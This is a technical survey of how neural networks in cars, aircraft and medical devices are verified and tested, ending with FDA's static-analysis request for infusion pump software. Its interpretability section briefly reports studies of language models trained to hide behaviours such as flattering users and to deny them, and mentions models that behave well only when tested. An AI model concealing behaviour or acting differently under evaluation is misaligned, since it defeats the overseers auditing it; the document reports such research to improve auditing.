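Rounding is a subtler problem, because many tools reason about exact numbers, while a computer rounds after each operation in a way that depends on the software and even on the order of additions. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed and so could not guarantee soundness. In the 2026 competition's group of 50 adaptive cruise control problems, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs, while two other tools each reported 17 counterexamples. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one problem received both a proof and a counterexample. The judges penalised none of the tools. Under the rules, a counterexample that fails by less than 0.0001 still earns points without overturning another tool's proof.

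A disagreement this small matters only when the output is almost exactly at the limit, and a developer can allow for it by proving a slightly stricter property. But it means a proof about the weights is incomplete without an analysis of the code that runs them. PyRAT, a tool from the French research institute CEA List, can account for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

Such tools may be rapidly becoming easier to build. Two researchers produced Vibecheck, which came second, in two months by having an AI coding agent write it. It settled 3,108 problems in the main track and had no wrong answers there.

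### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

The tools described so far treat the network as arithmetic and don't explain how it works. Another line of research starts from mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to work out what the parts of a network do. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a method called compact proofs. A researcher proposes an explanation of how the network reaches its answers. A program then uses the weights and the explanation to calculate a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy over a stated set of inputs. A faithful explanation gives a higher guaranteed minimum and a shorter proof.

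An explanation of how a network works can make proofs about it easier. In the tiny network, someone who understands that *y* is the distance between the two inputs also knows that *h*₁ and *h*₂ are never both positive, so a proof can skip that combination. In a network with thousands of units, skipping most combinations could make an otherwise infeasible proof feasible.

This could eventually matter for regulation, because it would let a reviewer measure how good a developer's explanation is. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) has the related goal of automatically discovering circuits with provable guarantees, where a circuit is a part of the network responsible for some behaviour. But a bound on accuracy requires the correct answer for every input it covers. A formula supplies these answers for a small mathematical task, whereas people have to supply them one at a time for camera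 images.

### The missing specification

To prove that its detector finds every pedestrian, a carmaker would have to show that whenever an image contains a pedestrian, the output includes a box around that person. A tool can check this only if the condition "contains a pedestrian" is written as a formula over pixel values, and nobody knows how to write one. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) points out that this difficulty is also why learned components suit such tasks.

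The basic difficulty, described in *CAMUS* (2019), is that every grid of pixel values is technically an image, but few look like anything, and nobody can describe which ones do. Breaking the concept into parts does not help. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), which assesses the ISO 26262 process, considers defining a pedestrian by legs, arms, a torso and a head, but each of these is as hard to define over pixels as the pedestrian.

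*Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) argues that without a proper description of the input images, formal static analysis can hardly achieve useful results on perception networks, whichever kind of bounds it uses. Competition results since then are consistent with that view, because the tools now handle much larger networks but the properties they prove about ordinary images still mostly concern small changes to those images.

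Robustness verification avoids the problem by starting from an image that a person has already labeled. If the label marks a pedestrian, the tool proves that the detector's answer stays the same for all slightly altered versions of that image. The proof does not cover other photographs. Robustness alone also does not make a detector good, since one that never reports a pedestrian is perfectly robust. Developers can partly address this by counting only images that the network also classifies correctly, as in the 66 percent figure above. That figure still describes a particular set of test images, and whether it holds on the road is a statistical question.

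Researchers have proposed several substitutes for the missing formula, including a simulator. *CAMUS* suggests making the simulator part of the verification problem and defining a pedestrian as whatever the simulator draws when given the settings for one. A tool could then try to prove that the detector finds the pedestrian for every permitted position, size and lighting. The tool would need a precise mathematical description of how the simulator draws, which *CAMUS* left for later work.

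A trained image generator is easier to include in the analysis because it is also a neural network. In *Generate and Verify* (2020), a tool searches the generator's few inputs instead of all possible pixel values. If the tool finds a failure, the generator can produce the image that caused it.

One group of problems in the 2026 competition works the same way. A generator network produces camera images of a vehicle at a chosen distance ahead, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The tools must check whether the estimate stays close to the chosen distance. Ladner and colleagues report that the best tools proved this for 8 of the 21 problems and found counterexamples for 12, on networks with up to 68 million weights. Current tools can evidently check whether an estimated distance is about right, which is much more useful than checking whether a label stays the same after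 a small change in brightness.

However, the proof covers only images that the generator can produce. If the generator cannot produce an image of a person pushing a bicycle at dusk, the proof does not apply to that scene. Someone still has to show that the generated images represent the road well enough, which requires comparing them with real images.

A third substitute is a reference network. In an example from *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a driving network chooses whether to steer, accelerate or slow down, and a second network recognises stop signs. The developer requires the driving network to respond correctly whenever the second network detects a stop sign, and so does not have to define one. The paper suggests that regulators might supply such reference networks.

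This would give a regulator something definite to name in a rule, but the proof would establish only that two networks agree. Both might miss the same faded sign, so the proposal requires training them on different data. One could also object that if the reference network were reliable enough to define the right answer, the carmaker should install it in the car. It might be too large or slow for a car's computer, but large networks are also harder to verify, so the regulator would have to choose between a good reference and a feasible proof.

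### Networks that do have a specification

Some learned components avoid the problem because their inputs are a few measurements with a clear physical meaning. The best-known example is a set of 45 networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its designers had calculated the best advice for each situation and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was too large to store easily on certified aircraft computers. As an experiment, engineers trained the networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes.

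Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It outputs either "clear of conflict" or one of four kinds of turn. Requirements are easy to write using these inputs and outputs. For example, if the other aircraft is close and approaching from the left, the network should advise a strong right turn.

Katz and colleagues checked ten such properties. They proved that 42 networks never output "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead under stated conditions. They also found an error in one network, which gave different advice from the table for a particular input. The network's developers planned to retrain it. For one property, Reluplex took an average of 2.7 hours per network where it could complete the proof. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 combinations of property and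 network within the limit of 116 seconds per combination.

So the objection that nobody can specify what a learned component should do is too broad. For small controllers, static analysis of the weights can produce proofs and find errors, much as it does for code. Similar methods apply to other networks with few inputs. In the same competition, α,β-CROWN settled all 80 problems about the stability of a controller for a small drone, and all 62 about networks that estimate how long an aircraft part will last. Some tools can also analyse a controller together with a mathematical model of the vehicle, for instance to show that a car keeps a safe distance over a given period.

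The same could be done for a pump whose network sets the infusion rate of a drug that raises blood pressure, based on the patient's weight and recent pressure readings. The developer could try to prove that the rate never exceeds a maximum, and that a higher pressure reading never leads to a higher rate. A simpler way to enforce the maximum would be to cap the rate with a single line of ordinary code after the network, and conventional static analysis could confirm that the cap always applies. Analyzing the weights would be worth the effort mainly for properties that are harder to enforce with a simple check, such as the one relating pressure to rate.

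Even for ACAS Xu, the specification was incomplete and open to revision. One property required that "clear of conflict" never be the lowest-ranked advice when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. It failed on 35 networks. The researchers then learned that this was acceptable, because the system is designed to favour repeating its previous advice. That may well be right, but someone judged the failure acceptable only after seeing the result. A rule requiring such proofs would have to specify who chooses the properties and who may excuse a failure.

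The ten properties also do not show that aircraft following the advice will avoid each other. Katz and colleagues left that question to future research. ACAS Xu had an unusual advantage because the original table already contained an answer for a very large number of situations. Networks that detect pedestrians or look for tumours in scans have no such table.

### An international standard for the method

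A rule-maker who wanted to name this kind of analysis could refer to an existing standard from ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023). It explains how to choose and apply formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that a system meets a requirement. The methods it covers include solvers and abstract interpretation, the family to which interval analysis belongs.

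The developer first describes the network as a mathematical model, then states the requirement mathematically and applies one of the methods. The result is a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion. The transformer results show that inconclusive analyses are common, so any rule based on the standard would have to specify what a developer should do about them.

The standard distinguishes several kinds of property, of which stability is the closest to robustness as described above. Stability is the extent to which the output stays the same when the input changes. A developer who uses a stability criterion must define at least the range of inputs, the range of outputs and the expected property. This is more precise than a requirement that only asks for "static analysis".

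One of its examples is a pair of medical scans of the same patient, for which a network should give the same answer. The scans are never identical, because the patient lies slightly differently or the image processing adds noise. Another is a photograph of a car, which the network should still recognise after any rotation of up to 5 degrees. Both kinds of variation are more realistic than changes to single pixels, and a manufacturer could state them for its own product.

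According to the ISO/IEC standard, a proof for one test image does not extend to other images, and properties that cover all inputs are easier to state when each input has a meaning of its own, as in aircraft collision avoidance. A stability criterion also requires knowing in advance what the network should output over the chosen range. The standard therefore helps a developer who has a specification, or at least a set of correctly labelled images, but it cannot supply either.

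A companion part covers statistical methods for cases where a proof is not feasible. ISO/IEC lists it as still a draft, with voting closed.

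## Testing, coverage and explanation methods for learned components

When a proof is not feasible, a developer can run the network on examples and count its mistakes. The developer can also measure how much of the network those examples exercised, try to explain its decisions, or search for conditions in which it fails. None of these methods requires a formula for what a pedestrian looks like, though several require people to label examples.

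### Statistical testing

In statistical testing, a tester runs the finished system on cases drawn at random from the conditions it will meet, then uses the number of failures to calculate an upper bound on the probability of failure. The method uses only the test results, so it works the same way for written code and trained weights.

ONR's figure of about 46,000 failure-free tests follows from requiring that a system which only just misses the target have at most a 1 percent chance of passing all *n* tests. If the target failure probability is *p*, this means

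(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.01

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − *p*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

*n* ≥ ln(0.01) / ln(1 − *p*)

For *p* = 0.0001 this is −4.60517 / −0.000100005, so the tester needs 46,050 tests. For small *p*, 4.6 / *p* is a good approximation.

| Failure probability to rule out | Tests for 50% confidence, no failures | Tests for 99% confidence, no failures | Tests for 99% confidence, one failure allowed |
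|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 459 | about 660 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 4,603 | about 6,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,932 | 46,050 | about 66,000 |

The last column applies only if the tester fixed the number of tests in advance. A tester who sees a failure at test 40,000 and then decides to continue to 66,000 gives the system a second chance that the calculation doesn't account for.

Many image networks would fail such a test almost at once. The best traffic-sign classifier in the 2026 verification competition is 96 percent accurate, so it misclassifies about one sign in 25. For networks like this, testers estimate the failure rate instead of expecting a run with no failures. If a detector misses 10 of 1,000 pedestrians, the tester can be 99 percent confident that it misses fewer than about 2 percent, provided the tests resemble real use.

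That condition is easy to break. Suppose a network that checks chest X-rays for collapsed lungs fails on 1 in 1,000 X-rays of children and never on X-rays of adults. If children supply 1 percent of the test X-rays, the network's overall failure probability is 1 in 100,000, well below a target of 1 in 10,000, and it has a 63 percent chance of passing all 46,050 tests. If a children's hospital then buys it, the same network will fail on 1 in 1,000 X-rays, ten times the rate that the tests appeared to rule out.

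A new city can have the same effect on a pedestrian detector. Suppose that 1 in 2,000 people in the test city carried an umbrella. The 46,050 tests then included about 23 people with umbrellas, and detecting all 23 shows with 99 percent confidence only that the detector misses fewer than 18 percent of such people. That bound is too weak for a city where it rains every other day and umbrellas are common.

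Testers can allow for some differences between the mix of cases in testing and the mix in use. *Research papers*, the publication list of the British safety consultancy Adelard, summarises a 2017 method by Peter Bishop and Andrey Povyakalo for estimating the confidence limit when the two mixes differ. The method would probably not help with a difference nobody had noticed.

Unnoticed differences matter a great deal for learned components, because a diagnostic network can rely on features unrelated to the disease, which researchers call shortcuts. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) lists studies in which networks relied on the hospital where an X-ray was taken, the maker of an MRI scanner or surgical markings on the skin. According to *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025), rules based on shortcuts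 work well on data like the training data and fail on other data. A test set from the same hospitals as the training data would therefore probably not reveal these shortcuts.

The tests must also be independent. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 46,050 frames in under 26 minutes, but consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a detector that recognises someone in one frame will usually recognise them in the next. A carmaker could instead count each encounter with a pedestrian as one test. A detector runs continuously, whereas ONR considers the method suitable for systems that act only when a demand occurs. Counting encounters would also bring the detector closer to those systems.

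The calculation also assumes that the system stays fixed, so the tester has to repeat the tests after any correction. Retraining a network may change every weight, which makes the earlier passes even weaker evidence about the new version than they would be after a one-line repair. A manufacturer that retrains its detector every month would need a fresh set of tests each time.

Someone has to determine the right answer for every test. If people mislabel 1 image in 1,000, a set of 46,050 contains about 46 wrong labels. A perfect network would appear to fail about 46 times, and the tester would have to review each failure by hand. A network trained on labels from the same people may also repeat their mistakes, and those errors would count as passes.

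### Neuron coverage

Testers of ordinary software use code coverage, the share of the code that their tests have run, to find untested parts. If no test runs the pump's alarm routine, every test can pass even if that routine has a fault. High coverage does not show that the code is correct, because a test can run faulty code without triggering the fault. For example, a single test with a dose of 5 runs the whole rate calculation but misses the overflow at a dose of 10.

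Code coverage is almost useless for measuring how thoroughly a neural network has been tested, because every input runs much the same code. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) found that a single randomly chosen input ran 100 percent of the code in most of the systems tested. The paper proposed measuring neuron coverage instead. This is the share of the network's individual units, called neurons, whose output rises above a chosen threshold in at least one test. The same single inputs covered less than 10 percent of neurons.

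Neuron coverage depends heavily on the threshold. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with six neurons, with outputs scaled from 0 to 1. The same input covers four neurons (67 percent) at a threshold of 0 and one neuron (17 percent) at 0.75.

The analogy with code is also limited, because a line of code that no test has run is untested, whereas a neuron with a low output has still run, and that output may be correct. Full coverage can also be easy to reach. In the small network that computes the distance between two numbers, the input (1, 0) turns on *h*₁ and the input (0, 1) turns on *h*₂, so two tests cover both units.

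DeepXplore, a tool by Pei and colleagues, uses neuron coverage to generate tests. It takes several networks trained for the same task and an unlabelled image on which they agree. It then alters the image step by step until one network disagrees with the others and new neurons rise above the threshold. A disagreement means that at least one network is probably wrong, so nobody has to label the image. The tool found thousands of errors in 15 networks, on average one per second on a laptop. For example, one steering network correctly steered left for a photograph of a road but steered right, into the guardrail, for a slightly darker copy.

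DeepXplore finds errors, but this is weak evidence that neuron coverage helps find them, because the tool also searches directly for inputs on which networks disagree. Harel-Canada and colleagues tested coverage more directly by generating 2,095 sets of test images for eight networks and checking whether the sets with higher neuron coverage contained more images that the network got wrong. Only 2 of 64 results showed a strong positive correlation, and 33 showed a negative one. Sets with higher coverage also tended to contain less natural images.

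Other studies reached similar conclusions. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) concluded that the several coverage measures it examined were not good indicators of how many faults a set of tests revealed. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with one measure of robustness and no significant correlation with another. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) examined a measure modelled on MC/DC, a strict form of code coverage used for critical aircraft software. Across 200 sets of 1,000 images, coverage had a correlation of −0.54 with the share of adversarial images, which are altered slightly to fool a network.

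Most of these studies count adversarial images as the faults to find, which weakens their evidence. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that coverage differs from the ability to reveal faults. A test set of only unusual cases may reveal many faults but leave ordinary cases untested, and a good test set needs both. This is a reasonable defence of coverage as an idea, but it doesn't establish what a high coverage score is useful for.

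Some newer coverage measures are better indicators of faults. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) measures coverage of "critical pathways" through a network, and found that tests covering more of them failed more often in every case examined. Kim and colleagues also cite input domain coverage, which correlates strongly with fault detection. It ignores the neurons and counts how many combinations of image features the tests include.

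Kim and colleagues mainly examine Neural Coverage (NLC), a leading measure from 2023 that uses the spread of neurons' outputs and needs no threshold. For a single neuron, NLC equals the variance of its outputs. Two tests that give outputs of 10 and −10 score 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers the score to 62.5, even though the original tests are still in the set. NLC's designers proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. In experiments, reordering the same tests lowered the score by up to 10 percent. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can't use it to decide when to stop.

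### Saliency maps and the randomisation tests

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that mattered most to a network's decision. The simplest method calculates the gradient for each pixel, which is how much the network's score would change if that pixel changed slightly, and colours the pixels with large gradients. For the tiny distance network at the input (0.8, 0.3), the output is *x*₁ − *x*₂, so the gradient is 1 for the first input and −1 for the second. If a chest X-ray shows a collapsed lung, a reviewer would hope to see the map highlight that lung.

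A convincing saliency map may depend little on the network it is meant to explain. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests. In the first, the tester replaces the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compares the maps before and after. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that stays the same can't be showing what the trained network learned. In the second, the tester shuffles the labels of the training images, trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels, and compares its maps with those of the original network.

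Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which produces a coarser map from one of the network's last layers. Guided BackProp, which discards negative values while calculating the gradient, failed, as did its combination with GradCAM. Their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without a trained network.

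After randomisation, the signs of the values in the maps from two other popular methods no longer matched the original, but the outline of a bird in the photograph was still visible. Someone judging these maps by eye could easily have accepted them.

Medical studies have found the same problem. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) tested eight methods, and each failed at least one of its criteria. Five failed the weight test on one set of images, and two failed it on another. All eight were worse at locating abnormalities than networks trained for that purpose, which the study recommends using instead. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* applied the label test to networks that diagnose glaucoma from photographs of the eye, and discarded two of seven methods. For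 one of those two, the maps from correctly and wrongly trained networks had a median correlation as high as 0.75.

*CSFINet-Based Multimodal MRI Image Segmentation and Survival Prediction*, a study of 47 test patients, describes the weight test as the minimum a method must pass to be measuring the network. The study adds that its measurements don't show that the maps identify clinically meaningful structures. *From Explainable to Explained AI* (2025) argues that a saliency map is a measurement, not an explanation. If the map highlights part of a lung, a person still has to propose what the network detected there, and researchers seldom test such proposals. The paper suggests having a second model score images according to the proposed explanation, then comparing those scores with the network's.

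Explanation methods have nonetheless found real faults. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) used them to detect and reduce reliance on irrelevant features in four medical tasks. *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026) used them on models that predict from clinical notes when a patient will leave hospital. The audited models relied less on words that gave away the discharge, and their stated probabilities were more realistic. Their measured accuracy did not consistently improve and in several cases fell slightly, so a reviewer who looked only at accuracy might have preferred the unaudited models. The paper considers the lower accuracy acceptable because a model that finds the word "discharge" in a note is not predicting anything.

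### Interpretability as a check on a finished network

Interpretability researchers also study what happens inside a network, and much of their recent work is on language models. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey this work in *Understanding AI from the Inside* and ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They say it is not clear that current interpretability methods can deal with the failures that ordinary testing handles badly.

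The case for trying internal inspection is that ordinary testing also has limits. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) argues that regulators increasingly assume the existence of evidence that behavioural tests cannot supply. It proposes adding internal inspection to outside evaluations, starting with a pilot. Inspection could in principle reveal, for instance, that a model behaves well only when it is being tested.

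Many interpretability methods can't reliably tell a trained network from a random one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" brain regions using standard statistics. The paper collects evidence that several families of interpretability method likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It recommends comparing every finding with the result for a randomised network, which extends the test used by Adebayo and colleagues. It also describes the harder problem that several incompatible explanations may fit the same network equally well.

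A prominent explanation method is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the internal values of the network being studied as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Researchers then try to attach a meaning to each feature. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four designs on artificial data built from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two versions of the data, three of the designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, although they reproduced the data fairly well.

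The researchers also trained autoencoders on real language models while holding part of each autoencoder at or near its random starting values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 on a standard measure of how interpretable their features are, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. A high score on this measure is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the features the model uses.

Another way to judge these tools is by whether they help someone discover or predict what a model does. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, and to deny them when asked. An AI agent then investigated each model with different tools. Tools that examine the model's internal values helped with some models, but the most effective tools only sent the model varied prompts and read its replies.

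Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, a language model misstated the range of a small function in 26 of 30 attempts when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". The researchers collected many such cases and asked an AI agent to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. The agent predicted no better with any of three interpretability tools, including sparse autoencoders, than it did from reading the conversation alone. The tools usually detected both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never the causal link between them.

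These results concern language models, and a tool that fails on them might still work on a small image network. But in both studies, changing the input and running the model again was at least as informative as examining the model's internals. Karvonen and colleagues found the cause of the "max" and "min" error this way, and a complete investigation of this kind cost $1 or $2. A tester can examine a pedestrian detector in much the same way by changing the light, the weather or the person's clothes.

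### Corrupted inputs

In corruption testing, a tester damages labelled images in controlled ways and measures how quickly the network's performance falls as the damage gets worse. Typical damage includes noise, blur, fog, glare and dirt on the lens. With ten kinds of damage at five strengths, 1,000 labelled images become 50,000 tests. The original labels apply as long as a person could still see the labelled object, such as a pedestrian. The tests are not independent, however, because they show only 1,000 different scenes.

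Some tests of learned components work without labels. For a steering network, the tester can require that the chosen angle stay about the same when the image becomes slightly darker or rain appears. This kind of requirement is called a metamorphic relation. Harel-Canada and colleagues describe two tools that use such relations: DeepTest, which shifts, rotates and otherwise transforms road photographs, and DeepRoad, which uses an image generator to add rain or snow. The DeepRoad experiments suggested that generated weather could expose new faults.

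Unlike robustness verification, corruption testing covers only the images the tester runs, but it works on a network of any size and can include far more realistic image damage. It shows which conditions hurt performance, but calculating a failure rate from the results also requires data on how often those conditions occur in real use, such as how often there is fog of each thickness.

The tester must also think of a condition before testing for it. Pei and colleagues mention a Tesla that crashed into a trailer while Autopilot was engaged, because the system did not recognise the white trailer against a bright sky. They say Tesla's tests did not include this situation. Adding noise or blur to ordinary traffic photographs would not have produced it either.

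### Subgroup analysis

An average can hide a group for which the network works badly. In subgroup analysis, the tester divides the test cases by features such as age, sex, hospital or scanner model and calculates the results for each group.

Testing subgroups separately can expose a shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain into the chest, and *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* lists chest drains among the features that networks have learned to use as shortcuts. Suppose a test set contains 100 collapsed lungs, 80 of them with a drain, and a network detects all 80 of these but only 10 of the other 20. Its overall detection rate is 90 percent, but the rate is only 50 percent for patients without a drain, who are the ones still waiting for a diagnosis.

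The method gives imprecise results for small groups. If a network finds 45 of the 50 collapsed lungs in a group, its measured detection rate is 90 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 78 to 97 percent. Combining characteristics shrinks the groups quickly. Two sexes, four age bands, five hospitals and three scanner makers give 120 groups, so 1,200 positive cases leave an average of ten in each. With so many comparisons, some groups will look bad by chance, and a tester who reports only the worst group will overstate the problem.

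The tester also needs a record of which test cases have the feature. Hospitals usually record a patient's age, but someone may have to look at every X-ray to find the drains. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* also reports that networks can use subtle cues in medical images that people do not notice. Testers cannot divide a test set by a feature they don't know about, though dividing it by hospital may still reveal that something is wrong.

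### Simulated driving

A simulator can produce scenes that would be rare or dangerous on a road, such as a child running out from behind a parked van. The tester describes the scenario with values such as the child's speed, the distance to the car and the height of the sun, and varies them over many runs. Because the simulator places the child, it automatically supplies the correct label for every image. The simulation can also include the braking system to show whether the car stops in time.

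This last ability matters because a wrong output for one image may be harmless. The steering error that DeepXplore found was for a single photograph. On a real road, the next frame would arrive a fraction of a second later, and the car might correct itself or might already have turned too far. Testing on single photographs can't show which would happen, but simulating the whole drive can suggest an answer.

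There are still too many possible scenarios to run them all. Ten settings with five values each give almost 10 million combinations. Search methods similar to DeepXplore's can steer the simulator towards failures. Because such a search deliberately favours scenarios likely to fail, the share of runs that fail does not estimate the failure rate on the road.

A failure in simulation is useful even if the simulator is imperfect, because engineers can stage the same scene on a test track and check whether the failure recurs. A pass is harder to rely on, because a pedestrian detector may have succeeded only because a simulated child had sharper edges than a real one, or because the simulator left out the glare from a wet road. ONR expects operators to justify the validity of simulated inputs to reactor systems, and simulated tests of cars raise the same difficulty.

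The direct way to justify a simulator is to repeat a random sample of its scenarios on a track and count how often the results agree. The calculation for statistical testing then applies to the simulator. To show with 99 percent confidence that fewer than 1 in 100 simulated passes would be failures on the track, a carmaker needs to repeat 459 randomly chosen passes there without a failure. The result would hold only for that detector, that simulator and the kinds of scene in the sample. The carmaker would still need evidence from real driving, because a track with dummies differs from a city street.

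## What the FDA asks of infusion pump software and of AI devices

FDA asked for static analysis of pump software after years of pump failures. According to FDA's *White Paper* (2010), the agency received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving infusion pumps from 2005 through 2009, and manufacturers carried out 87 recalls. Fourteen were in FDA's most serious class, for devices with a reasonable probability of causing death or serious harm. FDAnews' *FDA Targets Infusion Pumps in First Classwide Action* (2010) lists more than 500 reported deaths. A report does not prove that the pump caused the harm, but FDA concluded that many of the problems came from design and engineering and that they occurred across manufacturers and pump types.

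Static analysis would have helped with some of these faults but not others. *Trustworthy Medical Device Software* (Fu, 2011) describes overdoses that injured or killed patients because of key bounce, in which a pump's software sometimes registered a single keystroke as two and read 20 millilitres as 200. It also lists a case in which a buffer overflow shut a pump down, because the program had written past the end of the memory set aside for it. The patient received too little of the drug, the pressure inside the skull rose, and brain death followed.

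Static analysis tools routinely look for buffer overflows. They would probably have missed the key bounce, because code that treats two quick signals from a key as two digits is legal C. To catch it, someone would first have to specify how far apart two signals must be to count as separate presses.

In April 2010, the FDA wrote to pump manufacturers and offered to run static analysis on their code before they applied to sell a new or modified pump. Participation was voluntary. The FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative*, a later summary of the results, mentions the offer but does not report how many manufacturers accepted it. Some may have hesitated to reveal defects in their code to the agency that would decide whether they could sell the pump.

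### What FDA's own analysts found

FDA already had the staff for this work. It had set up a software forensics unit in 2004, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Finds Many Possibly Life-Threatening Medical Equipment Malfunctions Result From Software Problems*. Software problems were involved in 23 of the recalls FDA considered life-threatening in 2007.

FDA's software laboratory favoured static analysis partly because FDA's usual oversight had limits. That oversight concentrated on how a company developed its software and tested the finished system. In its account of its pump research, FDA wrote that examining the development process gives "only indirect insight" into software quality, and that comprehensive testing was so far possible only for the simplest systems. A modern pump may contain more than 100,000 lines of code.

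*Static Analysis Helps FDA Investigate Infusion Pump Defects*, in Medical Design Briefs, gives the most detailed published result. FDA investigators used the analyser CodeSonar on the 200,000 lines of code in a commercial device that had failed in use. The manufacturer knew of 118 bugs from complaints. CodeSonar found 82 of them, or about 70 percent, and another 45 errors that nobody had reported. The article's title mentions infusion pumps, but its text does not identify the device as one.

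Mobility Engineering's *Static Analysis* describes an FDA case study, possibly of the same device, in which CodeSonar found more than 100 defects in 210 person-hours. That is roughly two hours per defect, which seems like little effort for a device that can injure people.

The 70 percent detection rate is well above the 53 percent that the best single tool achieved on the most generous measure in the tests by Lipp and colleagues. But an executive of the company that sells CodeSonar wrote the article, and did not report the number of false alarms or explain what counted as finding a known bug. The 45 new errors are perhaps better evidence that the tool was useful, since the device was already on the market and the manufacturer's own checks had missed them. It is unknown how many of the 45 could have harmed a patient.

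Analysing failed devices was expensive for the FDA and came too late for the patients affected. The Gray Sheet's *CDRH Software Forensics Lab* reported that the agency hoped manufacturers would eventually pay for such analysis before their products reached the market.

### The request in the 2014 pump guidance

FDA originally intended to make its pump recommendations binding. In the 2010 white paper, it said it planned to turn its draft guidance into special controls, which are requirements in US regulations for a class of medical device. Manufacturers of both new and existing pumps would have had to follow the recommendations or do something reasonably equivalent.

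The 2014 Federal Register notice for the final infusion pump guidance calls the 2010 version a "special control draft guidance" but states that the final version binds neither FDA nor the public. Raoul Jetley, a researcher at FDA, told Medical Device Network that the agency encouraged static analysis but "will not mandate the use of a particular technique". Fu similarly wanted manufacturers to use static analysis as far as possible, but in 2011 he advised regulators to set outcomes and leave the choice of technology open.

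FDA's *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014) states in one sentence that a manufacturer should "provide a static analysis of all software in your infusion pump system". It defines "should" as "suggested or recommended, but not required". FDA later added a note at the front directing manufacturers to its 2023 guidance on software documentation, but the sentence on static analysis remains.

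The FDA names no tool or set of coding rules. It does not specify how deep the analysis should go, which defects it should rule out or how many warnings may remain. The laboratory's explanation of static analysis does not clarify these points, because it covers both searching for patterns that suggest errors and proving properties of the code.

However, "all software" is broader than FDA could have intended. FDA defines the pump system to include the network and any device connected to the pump, which would cover a hospital's own servers. The manufacturer has no access to most of that code. It may also lack the source code for any commercial operating system inside the pump. In practice, the manufacturer and the reviewer have to agree on where the analysis stops.

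The hazard tables in the guidance show more clearly what the analysis is for. The causes of software failure that FDA lists include buffer overflows, variables that the program reads before giving them a value, and memory that it never releases. Common static analysis tools look for all three. The tables also list incorrectly set alarm thresholds and algorithmic errors that deliver a dose unevenly, which a tool cannot recognise without a specification.

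The safety case partly makes up for the missing detail. FDA recommends that the arguments in it explain why the evidence is sufficient and how much confidence it deserves. A manufacturer that relies on a static analysis report to show that the pump cannot crash would therefore have to explain why the tool would have found the relevant errors. That would be difficult to do for a heuristic tool without other evidence. FDA reviewers also compare the arguments with reports from pumps already in use.

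### How premarket review gives the request force

Most new pumps reach the US market through a premarket notification, known as a 510(k) after the section of the law that requires it. In it, the manufacturer must compare the new pump with an older one. The FDA expects most changes to a pump to need a new submission.

If a submission contains no static analysis, the reviewer can ask for it or for an explanation of what the manufacturer did instead. The review then stops until the manufacturer answers. The manufacturer can't sell its finished pump in the meantime, so it has a strong reason to include the analysis in the original submission.

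FDA tested its wider request for safety cases in a pilot with 30 submissions between April 2010 and August 2012. In its summary of the initiative, FDA reported that it cleared more pumps and that manufacturers withdrew fewer submissions but took longer to answer its questions. Its own review time did not change significantly. The pilot was small and does not show how much the static analysis reports contributed to these results.

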